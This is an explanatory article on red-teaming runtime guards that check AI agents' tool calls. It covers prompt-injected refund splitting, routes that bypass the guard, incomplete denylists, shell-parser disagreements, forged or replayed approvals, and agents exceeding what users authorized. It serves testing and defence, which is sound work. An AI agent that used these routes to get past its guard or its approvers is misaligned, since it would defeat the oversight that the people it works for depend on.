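# Red-teaming the guards between AI agents and their tools: self-commissioned tests and independent audits

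## What a runtime guard does and who tests it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly requesting actions and reading the results. Each request is a tool call, which software outside the model carries out, for instance by running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. A runtime guard (or guard) inspects a tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to another reviewer.

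Companies install guards because models don't reliably follow the rules they are given. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an unguarded agent at a simulated airline help desk with a written policy. Of the agent's tool calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% under a laxer reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm. Guards can fail too, and the usual way to find out how is to have people try to get past them.

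### One refund, from proposal to effect

A hypothetical office agent at a furniture shop is allowed to edit files on the shop's shared drive and issue refunds through its payment provider. A customer emails to say that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order and proposes a call to the refund tool that would return €80 to the card used to buy the lamp. The proposal is structured text. Before any money moves, the harness, the program that runs the loop around the model, passes the proposal to the guard.

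The guard now has the tool, the arguments, some record of the session so far and a policy. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such runtime, defines the decision as a function of those four inputs, D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}, where "prompt" means asking a person. Other guards have more options. The guard in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) can also run the action in isolation or inspect a script before letting it start.

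If the guard allows the call, the harness passes it on, the provider pays the customer, and the model receives a confirmation as text. If the guard denies the call, the model receives a refusal and will often try something else. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026) returns the violated rule and a hint, which raised task success for four of five models compared with a bare refusal. The hints may also help an attacker who can read them.

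An agent may propose several calls at once, and a person may reject one call when another has already run. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a runtime that avoids this by settling every pending question in a batch before starting the first approved call.

All of this assumes that the call reaches the guard. Suppose the shop also keeps a spreadsheet of pending refunds, which a bookkeeping program pays out every night, and the agent is allowed to edit files. If the guard inspects only calls to the refund tool, the agent can trigger a refund by editing the spreadsheet, and the guard won't check it. Coverage is the share of routes to a forbidden effect that pass through the guard, which in this shop is one out of two.

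*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths from an agent's decision to an effect and works out which of them a guard can check from each of several positions. Five of the paths escape guards at every position outside the operating system's kernel, including jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and background processes that outlive the call that started them. A monitor in the kernel observes nearly everything, but its records lack the content of messages, so it would have trouble telling a proper refund from an improper one. Most of this analysis is reasoning about designs, since the test workload exercised four of the 15 paths. The paper calls an action "bypassed" if the guard doesn't check it. Testers need a broader definition, because a guard can also inspect an action and still let a forbidden effect through.

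### Four kinds of guard, and the sandbox

The simplest guard compares each call with a list of allowed or forbidden commands. For the office agent, the list might allow refunds and file edits and forbid deletions. This check is fast and anyone can read the list, but it doesn't distinguish a refund of €80 from one of €8,000. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works partly this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can stop and ask when a command is outside a trusted set. How well such a guard works depends on what is on the list. Similarly, *AgentTrust* (2026) says that the coverage and precision of the pattern-matching guardrails Invariant Labs publishes for tool calls depend on the policy the user supplies.

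Rules over parsed arguments go further. The guard splits the call into fields and checks each one, for example whether the amount is below the limit or whether the card is the one that bought the goods. In a banking test, Yu, Kim and Choi's guard enforced a rule that the agent may pay only parties whom the user has named or who already appear in the transaction history. The guard decides in microseconds without calling a language model, but it also enforces a faulty rule exactly as written. When Yu, Kim and Choi had a model turn a written policy into rules, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past the first step, so they had to add a pass that catches such rules before they go live.

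Some decisions depend on what the agent is supposed to be doing. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which is fine for a weather query but alarming just after the agent has read private files. For such cases, a guard can use a second language model to judge the proposed call, which it reads perhaps alongside the conversation and the task. This model can weigh a customer's story against the delivery record, which a fixed rule handles badly. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a guard of this type, their simulations took 74% longer on average. It is unclear whether the judging model decides better than rules. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same structured facts to logic rules, hand-written heuristics and a model, and all three classified all 20 runtime scenarios correctly. Twenty scenarios are too few to show which is better, and real deployments don't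 supply facts in such a neat form.

The last kind of guard is a human approver, who reads a summary of the call and clicks yes or no. A shop manager may know that this customer has claimed three broken lamps since spring, but she may also be clicking through her fortieth request of the morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably harmless. Auto mode replaces the human approver with a model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

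Most products combine these. The furniture shop could use a list to forbid deletions, a rule for the refund limit, a model for small refunds and the manager for large ones.

A sandbox limits what a process can do, without judging individual requests as a guard does. If the office agent's sandbox permits writing only in the Orders folder, a write to the Payroll folder fails whatever the reason for it. A refund to the wrong person still goes through, because the sandbox has to leave the payment provider reachable. One advantage sandboxes have over many guards is that their limits can also apply to the programs a command starts, as OpenAI notes of Codex. A guard that reads the original command may miss those programs. A test report should distinguish the sandbox's effects from the guard's. Toyoda and colleagues do so by counting an action as "prevented" when something outside the guard's policy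 stopped it and as "checked" only when it reached the guard.

### Why a bypass needs a stated claim

A stated claim specifies in writing which effects the guard is meant to stop, and for which tools, users and threats. A bypass is a case where an effect the claim forbids happens while the guard is running, so without a stated claim, no unwanted effect counts as a bypass.

Here is a vague claim for the office agent: "The guard prevents harmful actions." A tester who gets a €90 refund paid to the wrong customer cannot tell whether she has found anything. The maker can answer that €90 is not really harm, or that the guard was never meant for that sort of case, and no document settles it. A testable version is longer and duller:

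> With the guard in its default settings, and assuming that an attacker can write any email or document the agent reads, the office agent cannot refund more than €100 in total on one order, or pay any card other than the one used for the purchase, without a manager's approval. For smaller refunds to the original card, the guard stops at least nine in ten of those the order record does not justify. These limits cover the refund tool and the file editor, but not staff who log in to the payment provider themselves.

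Now suppose three things happen at the shop.

An email with planted instructions leads the agent to refund €80 three times on one order. The guard compares each refund with the €100 limit but doesn't add them up, so €240 leaves the account without a manager's approval. This bypass works because the guard's design wrongly assumes that a limit on each call also limits the total for the order. Keeping a running total for each order fixes this. Four refunds of €60 or twelve of €20 would also get through, but these are variants of one root cause, meaning the single design flaw behind a group of bypasses. Testers count a root cause once, however many variants exploit it.

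In the next case, a customer says that a lamp never arrived, but the delivery record has his signature. The judging model reads both and allows a €60 refund. Shop policy forbids this refund, but the guard's maker claimed only to catch nine in ten forbidden refunds, so a single error of judgment doesn't disprove the claim. The error is counted as a miss, and the claim fails only if there are too many misses.

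Finally, an employee opens the provider's website and refunds a friend. The shop loses money while the guard is running, but the claim excludes this case because the agent had no part in it.

An attack outside a guard's stated scope can still do harm. In the banking test, Yu and colleagues' guard refused every payment to the attacker's own account. In 8 of 288 attack runs, however, the agent sent the injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits. These payments didn't bypass the guard, but a buyer might still conclude that the policy is too weak. A guard's exclusions therefore deserve as close a reading as its promises. Yu lists both side by side for Metis. For example, the runtime relies on each tool to declare its permission needs correctly, and the evidence does not establish that tools have no hidden side effects.

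### Red-teaming and three rates

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorized to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Red-teaming a guard means trying, as an attacker would, to cause an effect that the claim rules out. Attackers of agents often use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read while working.

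Three rates describe the outcome, and people often confuse them. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the fraction of forbidden actions that the guard lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the fraction of permitted actions that the guard stops. The attack success rate is the fraction of attack attempts that reach their goal against the whole system, including the guard.

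Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get an improper refund out of the office agent. In 150 of them, the agent ignores the planted text. In each of the other 50, it proposes one forbidden refund, and the guard stops 46 of these and lets 4 through. The miss rate is 4/50, or 8%, and the attack success rate is 4/200, or 2%. In a normal week the agent also makes 950 permitted calls and the guard stops 19 of them, a false-block rate of 2%. If testers later find that three of the 150 apparent failures had worked through the nightly spreadsheet, the attack success rate rises to 7/200, or 3.5%, but the miss rate stays at 8% because the guard never received those three actions.

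A low attack success rate may be due in large part to the agent, so measuring the guard's effect requires a run without it. Qin and colleagues ran 91 attacks against agents without a guard, and only 36.3% succeeded against one built on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20.9% against one built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With the guard on, the rates fell to 5.5% and 3.3%. The Haiku agent had the lower final rate, but in both cases the guard left about 15% of the original successes, which suggests that the difference lies mostly in the models.

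The false-block rate should be reported with the other two because a guard that blocks every call has a miss rate of zero. During development, Yu and colleagues found a rule that blocked 95.9% of its tool's calls in runs where the agent had done the task correctly.

A held-out set is a set of test cases that the people tuning the guard never see, so they cannot get a good score by fitting the guard to those cases. In an adaptive test, the testers revise their attacks based on how the guard responds, as a determined attacker would. Adaptive tests seem to be rare. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published for a policy-based monitor, and it used a single attack template.

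### Who may test

The shop, or anyone else thinking of relying on the guard, will want to know who did the testing. There are four arrangements.

| Testers | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who decides on publication | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's staff | Maker | Maker | Maker | Code, logs, settings |
| Outsiders whom the maker pays | Maker | Maker, by contract | Usually the maker | Whatever the contract grants |
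| Outsiders with their own funding and the maker's cooperation | Testers or their funder | Both sides negotiate | Both sides negotiate | Some private access |
| Outsiders without cooperation | Testers or their funder | Testers | Testers | The product as any customer gets it |

A self-commissioned test is one that the guard's maker orders and whose scope the maker controls. It is an in-house test if the maker's staff run it, and a commissioned test if the maker chooses and pays outsiders to run it. In an independent test, the maker does not control the scope, funding or publication.

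A test by a paid outside firm can be both external and self-commissioned. It is external because the testers don't work for the guard's maker, and self-commissioned because the maker decided what they would look at. If the maker hires a security firm for two weeks to attack the refund tool, the firm may do excellent and honest work and still never open the spreadsheet. The maker then decides whether the shop gets to read the report. If the shop had hired and paid the same firm, the test would not be self-commissioned, though the people and their methods might be identical.

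The common label "third-party" obscures this difference. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the company and calls paid contractors second-party. Companies use the term more loosely. According to the same survey, pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, marketed an audit as "third-party" although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors; researchers objected in an open letter. AlgorithmWatch, a group that audits online platforms without a contract, doubts that second-party audits can be independent at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses "third-party assessments" for work that its member firms arrange "where appropriate", and says this work adds "methodological independence".

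Independence is a matter of degree, because outsiders with their own funding can still depend on the maker for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recounts how government institutes in the UK and the US tested AI models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But it adds that when developers grant private access, they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Outsiders who work without the maker's cooperation avoid that influence but have less access. They can attack their own installation of the guard and publish what they find, but they may have to guess at the code, the settings and sometimes even the claim they are testing.

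## Failures in which the guard does not check what is actually carried out

A guard can apply all its rules correctly and still let a forbidden effect through when the action it checked isn't the one carried out. The action may never reach the guard, the guard's list may have no entry for it, or the guard may interpret a request differently from the program that runs it.

Flaws in guards are not rare. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval of shell commands, the text commands that coding agents use to operate a computer. Ten mainstream coding agents accounted for 58 of them, and a single open-source agent, OpenClaw, accounted for the other 113. These counts partly reflect how hard people looked for flaws, so OpenClaw isn't necessarily twice as bad as the other ten combined.

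### Routes the guard does not watch

The furniture shop's guard missed refunds made through the spreadsheet because its designer had assumed that money could leave only through the refund tool. An old principle in computer security, complete mediation, requires a check on every action that can produce a protected effect. A guard must therefore check every route to each effect that it is claimed to prevent. A guard that checks fewer routes may still be useful, but the claim should list the routes the guard does not check.

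Complete mediation is easy to lose, even for people who have thought hard about their rules. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built a guard for a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. The guard tried each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and committed the result only if its checks passed. One check was supposed to keep casualty records out of computer systems with no right to medical data. But three of the five tools that could place a record somewhere bypassed this check, namely those for creating a record, copying one and deriving a summary from one.

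Kekatos and colleagues write that they found each gap by a different accident. They found one while auditing tools with equivalent effects, another in a test that changed the order of the agent's steps, and the last when a live agent ran into it on its own. By then they had finished the rest of their evaluation, including 400 randomly varied scenarios in each of two domains. The scenarios varied distances, timings and the contents of records, but only around attacks the researchers had already thought of, so running more might not have helped. They repaired the guard and repeated all the experiments, but still don't claim that their audit was exhaustive.

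Their repair included a test that starts from the tools instead of from known attacks. For every tool that can place a record, the test tries to place one somewhere forbidden and requires a refusal. All five tools now pass. A tester at the furniture shop could do the same with a dummy account by listing every way the agent could cause money to leave, trying each one, and comparing the account with the guard's log. If the money moved and the log has no entry for the action, the guard doesn't cover that route. If the log shows that the guard allowed the action, the fault lies elsewhere. Such a test finds gaps only on the listed routes, and it has to be run again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

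Some routes around the guard don't involve a tool call. Li found that Codex, while starting up in an untrusted folder, ran a program specified in the folder's settings. This happened outside the sandbox and before the model's first turn, so a guard on tool calls had nothing to inspect. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a similar flaw in early versions of Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Guards can also miss ordinary tool calls, such as the file edits that Claude Code's auto mode left unchecked, which a later section covers.

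Where the guard sits also matters. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve open-source agents for automated penetration testing, seven of which had guardrails. It describes these guardrails as part of the software that issues tool calls, while a separate worker carries the calls out. Anyone who takes over the worker can therefore act without issuing a call that the guardrail would inspect.

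The most thorough repair is to move the check to a point that all routes share. At the shop, this could be the program that sends payouts to the provider, since refunds from both the tool and the spreadsheet go through it. As with a monitor in the kernel, the check would have less context there, because the payout program receives the amount and the card but no information about whether the lamp arrived broken. The shop might keep the judging model where it is and enforce only the €100 limit in the payout program. Or it could remove the agent's access to the spreadsheet, which is simpler if the agent doesn't need it.

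A guard placed at the right point must still establish who made the request. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes an agent harness that could run a tool named in a user's request even though the model had not called it. *CVE-2026-18236*, in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes how Google's Agent Development Kit accepted forged confirmations because it didn't match them with the original tool call. Kekatos and colleagues had a related problem because their agent had access to the tools that grant permission to release a record, so it could grant itself permission and then release the record. Their guard now records who issued each permission and ignores any that the agent issued.

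### Lists that leave out an alternative

In the next class of failure, the guard receives the request and reads it correctly, but the request matches no entry on the list. For example, the office agent's list forbids deletions, but an agent that may edit files can still destroy an order by replacing its contents with a blank page. Whoever wrote the list assumed that they could name every way of causing the forbidden effect.

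Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often this assumption fails. They collected 1,709 denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent must not run, from public software projects on GitHub. The projects used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and their lists contained 13,332 rules. Chen and Lin looked at seven effects on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. They took a list to target an effect if it blocked at least one command that produces it. They called the list incomplete for that effect if another command on the same computer could produce it without matching any rule. For each effect, they then computed:

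share of incomplete lists = (lists that target the effect and miss at least one alternative) / (lists that target the effect)

The result varied between effects, with the seven shares ranging from 69.0% to 98.6%. Each share has its own denominator. Rashidi's survey attributes the spread to the class of bypass, which is not how Chen and Lin define it.

These shares are not miss rates, because a list counts as incomplete if it overlooks even one command, no matter how many it blocks. They also don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

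To find the alternatives, Chen and Lin took the commands on a standard Linux installation and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each command's documentation and propose ways to use it to produce one of the seven effects. Language models sometimes make up options that don't exist, so a proposal counted only if it worked. A program ran each proposal in a sandbox with newly created files containing marker text, then checked for the effect. For example, the marker text had to appear in the output for a read, the file had to be gone for a deletion, and the new permissions had to match a target that differed from the old ones for a permission change. A command that gave an error still counted if the effect occurred. When a proposal failed, the model received the error and could revise the proposal up to five times. The whole process took three hours and $25 of model use, so an attacker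 could do the same.

Because of this procedure, the alternatives very probably work on the system where Chen and Lin tried them. The true shares may be higher, because the model could have missed some alternatives. The implications for security are less clear. Chen and Lin infer a list's purpose from what it blocks, and they concede that determining it precisely would require interviewing the people who wrote the list. Someone who blocks the usual command for deleting files may only want to stop a careless agent, and the list may be good enough for that. The projects are also mostly small. Of the 1,709 lists, 1,629 come from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

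The agent does not necessarily run a command that the denylist misses. In the usual arrangement, a command on neither the denylist nor the list of permitted commands goes to a person or a judging model. Chen and Lin reply, fairly, that people approve nearly everything they are asked about, but a tester should still confirm that the forbidden effect took place before reporting a bypass of the whole guard.

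Professional developers have the same difficulty. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it sends these to the judging model even if the user has permitted them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a common text-processing utility that can also start other programs, and reported the omission to Anthropic.

Lengthening the lists is more practical for some effects than for others. To block permission changes completely, a list needed three more commands on average, which is manageable, but it needed 54 more to block file deletion and 217 more to block file reading. Many of the missing commands also have legitimate uses. Commands that can produce several of the seven effects got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can produce only one. Chen and Lin suggest that the people who write the lists deliberately leave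 off versatile commands because agents need them for other work. That seems plausible, although the data don't show why any command was left off.

A better repair is to describe what is permitted and to refuse or escalate everything else. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), for example, attributes a flaw in a function that installs software packages to an "incomplete blocklist". As a workaround for another flaw in the same function, AWS suggested that applications check each package name against strict rules for valid names rather than against a longer blocklist.

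A tester can look for this class of failure by writing down the effect that each entry on the list is there to prevent, then trying to produce that effect in another way. If the guard refuses the listed request but lets an equivalent one through, and its log shows that no rule matched, the list is incomplete. Adding only the tester's examples to the list doesn't fix the root cause, so the retest should use alternatives that the maker hasn't seen.

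### Requests that the guard and the program read differently

Suppose the office agent asks for a refund of "1.000" euros. The guard uses English number formats, so it reads this as one euro and approves it. The payment program uses German formats, in which the point separates thousands, so it pays out a thousand euros. Both programs work as their makers intended. The mistake was to assume that the same text would mean the same thing in both.

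Coding agents are prone to this because the guard and the shell both parse the text of a shell command. The guard splits the text into commands and their arguments, then decides whether to allow it. If it does, the agent passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. Li tested eight production coding agents that work this way: Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code.

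ParseGap, the testing framework that Li built, compares the two readings by their results. It first gives a command to the product's own, unmodified guard and records the decision. Separately, it runs the same command with Bash, a widely used shell, in an isolated container without network access. Monitors record which programs start and which files change, and a fixed policy determines which of those effects are forbidden. A command s counts as a violation under this condition:

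violation(s) ⇔ running s produces a forbidden effect, and the guard's decision on s is "allow"

The first half of the condition keeps harmless commands out of the count. Many computer-generated attack commands are garbled and do nothing when run. Counting them would credit a guard for blocking them or penalize it for allowing them. Li scored the guards only on the 4,174 of 4,546 candidate commands that produced a forbidden effect.

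Li then merged the variants that exploited the same decision in the code, which left 17 root causes across the eight agents. The table gives Li's counts, the assumption behind each type of flaw, and a way to repair it.

| Type of flaw | Root causes | False assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 7 | The guard and the shell split the text into the same commands | Run the parsed version that the guard approved |
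| Program options, environment settings or redirected output | 5 | A program known for reading files can only read | Approve particular uses of each program |
| Rule precedence | 1 | A user's permission settles every objection | Let no rule overrule a failed check |
| Confinement | 1 | An approved command needs no sandbox | Keep the sandbox on whatever the guard decides |
| Danger classifier | 1 | The classifier recognises every destructive command | Ask about anything not known to be safe |
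| Permissive default | 2 | People who run the agent unattended want few restrictions | Restrict unless the user chooses otherwise |

One of the parser flaws was in a library that both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use. It hid a second command from their guards, so the guards never applied the rules that forbade it. A guard can inherit a flaw from a component that its maker didn't write, so a tester who finds such a flaw should check which other products use the same component.

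Even a guard that parses a command correctly can misjudge what the program will do. Programs known for displaying or sorting text often have options that write a file or start another program. Li tried 55 such cases, and every guard allowed some of them. Continue allowed 9 and Mistral Vibe 20, although Mistral Vibe has 15 hand-written guardrails for individual programs. The other six allowed between 39 and 47. These guards used lists of permitted programs, which work better than denylists, but an entry that gives only a program's name permits everything the program can do.

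Codex had the confinement flaw. When Li tested its read-only sandbox alone, the sandbox prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases. But once the user had added the reading programs to the list of permitted commands, Codex ran approved commands outside the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 cases made lasting changes. A user who meant to permit only harmless reading had in effect turned off the protection against writing. Separate tests of the guard and the sandbox would have missed this, so a tester needs to test them together as well. Qwen Code had the precedence flaw. Its guard correctly detected a command nested inside another and decided to ask the user, but a rule permitting the outer command changed the decision to "allow".

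The flaw in the danger classifier, also in Codex, looks more like an incomplete list. The classifier rated as safe 27 of 28 commands that alter files in the project. The permissive defaults are a configuration issue.

Li also tested these flaws in the complete products, with a language model issuing the commands. Two models each operated all eight agents, and forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations. In 14 of these, the user had configured rules to prevent the effect. Under such rules, gpt-5.6-luna produced the effect in 32 of 33 trials and deepseek-v4.1-flash in 24 of 33. In six of the nine trials where the DeepSeek model did not produce the effect, it never issued a command, so the guard had nothing to block. The trials show that the flaws persist in the finished products, but the rates don't measure how often an attacker would succeed, because Li chose commands already known to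 get past the guards and asked the models directly to run them.

The study is a preprint by a single researcher, Li, who also proposes a replacement for these guards. Li reported the flaws to the vendors in November 2026 and, to give them time for repairs, withheld the exact triggers, so others cannot yet reproduce some of the results. Roo Code and Continue had already stopped active development, so their flaws may well remain.

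A tester can tell that the guard and the system read an action differently when the action in the guard's log doesn't match the one in the system's own records. To make this comparison, the tester needs a record of effects that doesn't come from the guard, such as a list of changed files or a statement from the payment provider.

The fix is to interpret the request once and carry out that interpretation. The shop's guard would convert "1.000" into a number of cents, check that number, and send it to the payment program instead of the text. Li's replacement guard, ShellPlan, does this for shell commands by turning the text into a structured plan, checking the plan, and executing it without a shell. A prototype that lacked rules for individual programs still allowed 32 of the 55 cases involving program options. The finished version also limits which options each program may use, and it allowed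 none of the 4,174 forbidden commands.

This strictness also hinders harmless work. In a trial with ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks under ShellPlan and 93 without a guard. The six strongest models still completed all 36 of their ordinary programming tasks, but the four smaller ones completed only 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33 without a guard, apparently because they were worse at rephrasing a refused command. In recorded sessions of real agents, ShellPlan approved 75% of the read-only steps in one collection but none of the 108 in another, where every command began with a change of folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

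A guard's approval can also go out of date if, after the guard approves a change to a file, the file's path comes to point somewhere else before the change is made. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Li found one in an early version of ShellPlan and fixed it by checking the path again when opening the file.

### What source code reveals fastest

The ways these researchers found the flaws suggest that access to the source code helps testers most with coverage and lists, though none of the researchers timed testers with and without it. With the code, a reviewer can search for every function that sends a payment or writes a file and see whether a check comes first, while an outsider has to guess which routes exist. Lists take even less work because a reviewer can read them directly. Chen and Lin could analyse 1,709 lists because the projects had published them.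 Claude Code's built-in list is in private code, so they had to reconstruct it by experiment and left it out of their main analysis. Flaws like those in Qwen Code's rule order and Codex's use of the sandbox should also show up quickly in the code, since they depend on the order in which the program makes its decisions.

Parser disagreements are harder to find by reading, because each parser can look reasonable by itself. Running both and comparing the results is probably faster, and it requires only a copy of the guard that the tester can run. Such a copy isn't always available, and Li left out closed products whose terms of use forbid automated benchmarking.

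Reading the code and running comparisons work well together. Li used both on ShellPlan and found eight security flaws in the first version and six more in the second. All 21 new attacks on the third version failed, but the same round of testing showed that ShellPlan let an agent change a code repository's settings when the folders were arranged in an unusual way.

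## Failures of judgment, approval and configuration

A guard can inspect the exact action a program then carries out and still let a forbidden effect through. The guard may misjudge the action, a person may have approved something other than what happens, or someone may have loosened the guard's settings beforehand.

### Misreading what the user permitted

Suppose the furniture shop's bookkeeper only wants a delivery address corrected, but tells the office agent to "sort out the Brandt order". The agent proposes a full refund. The judging model classifies refunds as risky, but allows this one because the bookkeeper asked the agent to do something about the order.

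According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses the company examined, the judging model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't permitted it to overwrite the shared history. The model also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined, and its collection of real cases contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the mix of errors may differ in other guards.

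The mistake is to assume that someone who wants a goal has permitted this way of reaching it. Whether a guard avoids this mistake depends partly on what it can read. Auto mode's judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor text planted in a file could lead the model to a bad decision. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the model can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. Still, restoring the missing text made the model worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the model then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

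When an agent hands a task to a helper agent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks as if a person had authorized it, whether or not anyone did. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the agent delegates it.

Rule-based guards tend to make the opposite error. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analysed 22 runs in which its checks raised false alarms. In 15, the user had authorized a recipient in ordinary prose, but the check used only a list of permitted recipients. The other seven involved ambiguous policies. One rule required the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company, even though the user had already chosen the file and the outside colleague to receive it.

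A tester therefore needs pairs of cases with the same goal, one in which the user permitted the action and one in which the user didn't. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns against writing the authorized scope into the test prompt, because the agent can then match the text instead of working out the limits. A judging model that reads the prompt could presumably do the same. For each case, the tester should record the user's exact words, the action with its target and extent, and the guard's decision with any reason it gives. Whoever labels the action as authorized or unauthorized should do so before seeing the guard's decision, which may otherwise influence the label.

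Requiring a statement from the user that covers the particular action, target and extent may not be enough to fix the problem. Auto mode's instructions already require the model to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and the model still makes these errors. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A judging model is better suited to a claim such as "at least nine in ten" than to one that allows no exceptions, so effects that must never happen need a fixed rule.

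### Harmless steps with a forbidden outcome

The shop's guard let three €80 refunds through because it never added them up, but the problem is not limited to sums of money. A guard that judges each call by itself also allows every sequence of the calls it allows individually, in any order and of any length. A claim that the guard prevents an outcome holds only if none of those sequences produces it.

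A limit of L on each payment call lets n calls move up to n × L, so no positive limit keeps the total under €100 for every n. The order of calls can matter too. Reading the payroll file is ordinary work, and so is emailing a supplier, but an email sent after reading the file may leak salaries. A guard that keeps no record of earlier calls must either block one of the two actions entirely or leave the risk in place. Judging single calls more accurately doesn't help, because each call is acceptable on its own.

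The fix is to give the guard a record of earlier actions. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this with a scripted agent that split a payment into pieces below the approval threshold. The split payment succeeded every time when the guard checked each piece separately and never when it added recent payments together. By default, their guard required a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. This limits the rate of spending but not the total, so enforcing the shop's limit for each order would need a count that doesn't reset.

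Other harmful sequences have no total to check. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, represent a run as a trajectory:

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T)

One red-teaming program starts from a list of the tool calls that an attacker's goal requires. It measures how far along this list the agent gets and uses partial progress to improve the next attempt. It was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work in which outside content contains planted instructions. In the workplace-chat tasks, 77.1% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic alternative.

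Zhu and Yang then built a guard that intervenes when a run starts to resemble one of the risky trajectories they had found. It cut the success rate of their own attacks to zero and of the other attacks they tried to nearly zero. However, the guard's examples came from the same red-teaming program and the tests from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard would handle sequences that nobody has found.

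Keeping a history has drawbacks. The record must cover every session and helper agent that can contribute to the outcome, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The record may contain private data, and using it can cause false blocks. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, one policy required agents to change strategy after more than three identical calls, to catch agents stuck in a loop. The check counted every identical request, so it also flagged an agent that reread a list of labels while adding new ones.

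A tester looking for sequence failures needs the calls in order, the guard's decision on each, and the final state, such as the total refunded on each order. If every decision follows the guard's rules and the final state still violates the claim, the sequence of calls caused the failure.

### Approvals that cover something else

When a guard escalates a call, the approver's decision must apply only to that call. Suppose the shop manager approves a €60 refund to the card used for the lamp. Her approval protects little if the agent can change the card number afterwards or use the approval twice. A design that allows this wrongly assumes that the approved and executed actions are the same. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this assumption.

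Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software developers use to build and run agents. They wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes, replacing the language model with a stub, and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime had no approval mechanism, and they assessed two such mechanisms in each of two others. They measured three properties by running the software.

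Binding means that nobody can change an action after it is approved. Of the eight mechanisms where binding could be measured, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In those that failed, the changed action could come from whoever resumed the paused run, an add-on that ran later, or a stored history. Google's Agent Development Kit, which once accepted forged confirmations, rejected all five mismatched ones, but it passed only in part because anyone who could write to its saved sessions could still change the action.

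Single use means that one approval permits one execution. Two of the seven mechanisms passed by asking for approval again on every call. In the other five, an approval worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state. On flood resistance, none of the seven limited the number of pending requests. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 requests, enough to wear down a careful manager.

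Kodathala and colleagues judged two further properties by reading code and documentation. The first is whether trusted software writes the request that the approver sees; most runtimes leave this to the developer. The second is whether an outsider could verify the record of an approval; by their reading, no runtime makes this possible. They marked 32 entries in their results as judgments and left them out of the counts. They also classed any approval function inside the agent's process as within the agent's reach by definition, without measuring it. All the results describe what a runtime provides by default, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

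The audit also shows why a retest should go beyond the case originally reported. An earlier report had found that Agno, one of the runtimes, could execute a substituted action in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the flaw in 3.1.3, the newest version they measured. That version no longer executed a call twice when someone repeated it, but it did after a return to an earlier saved state.

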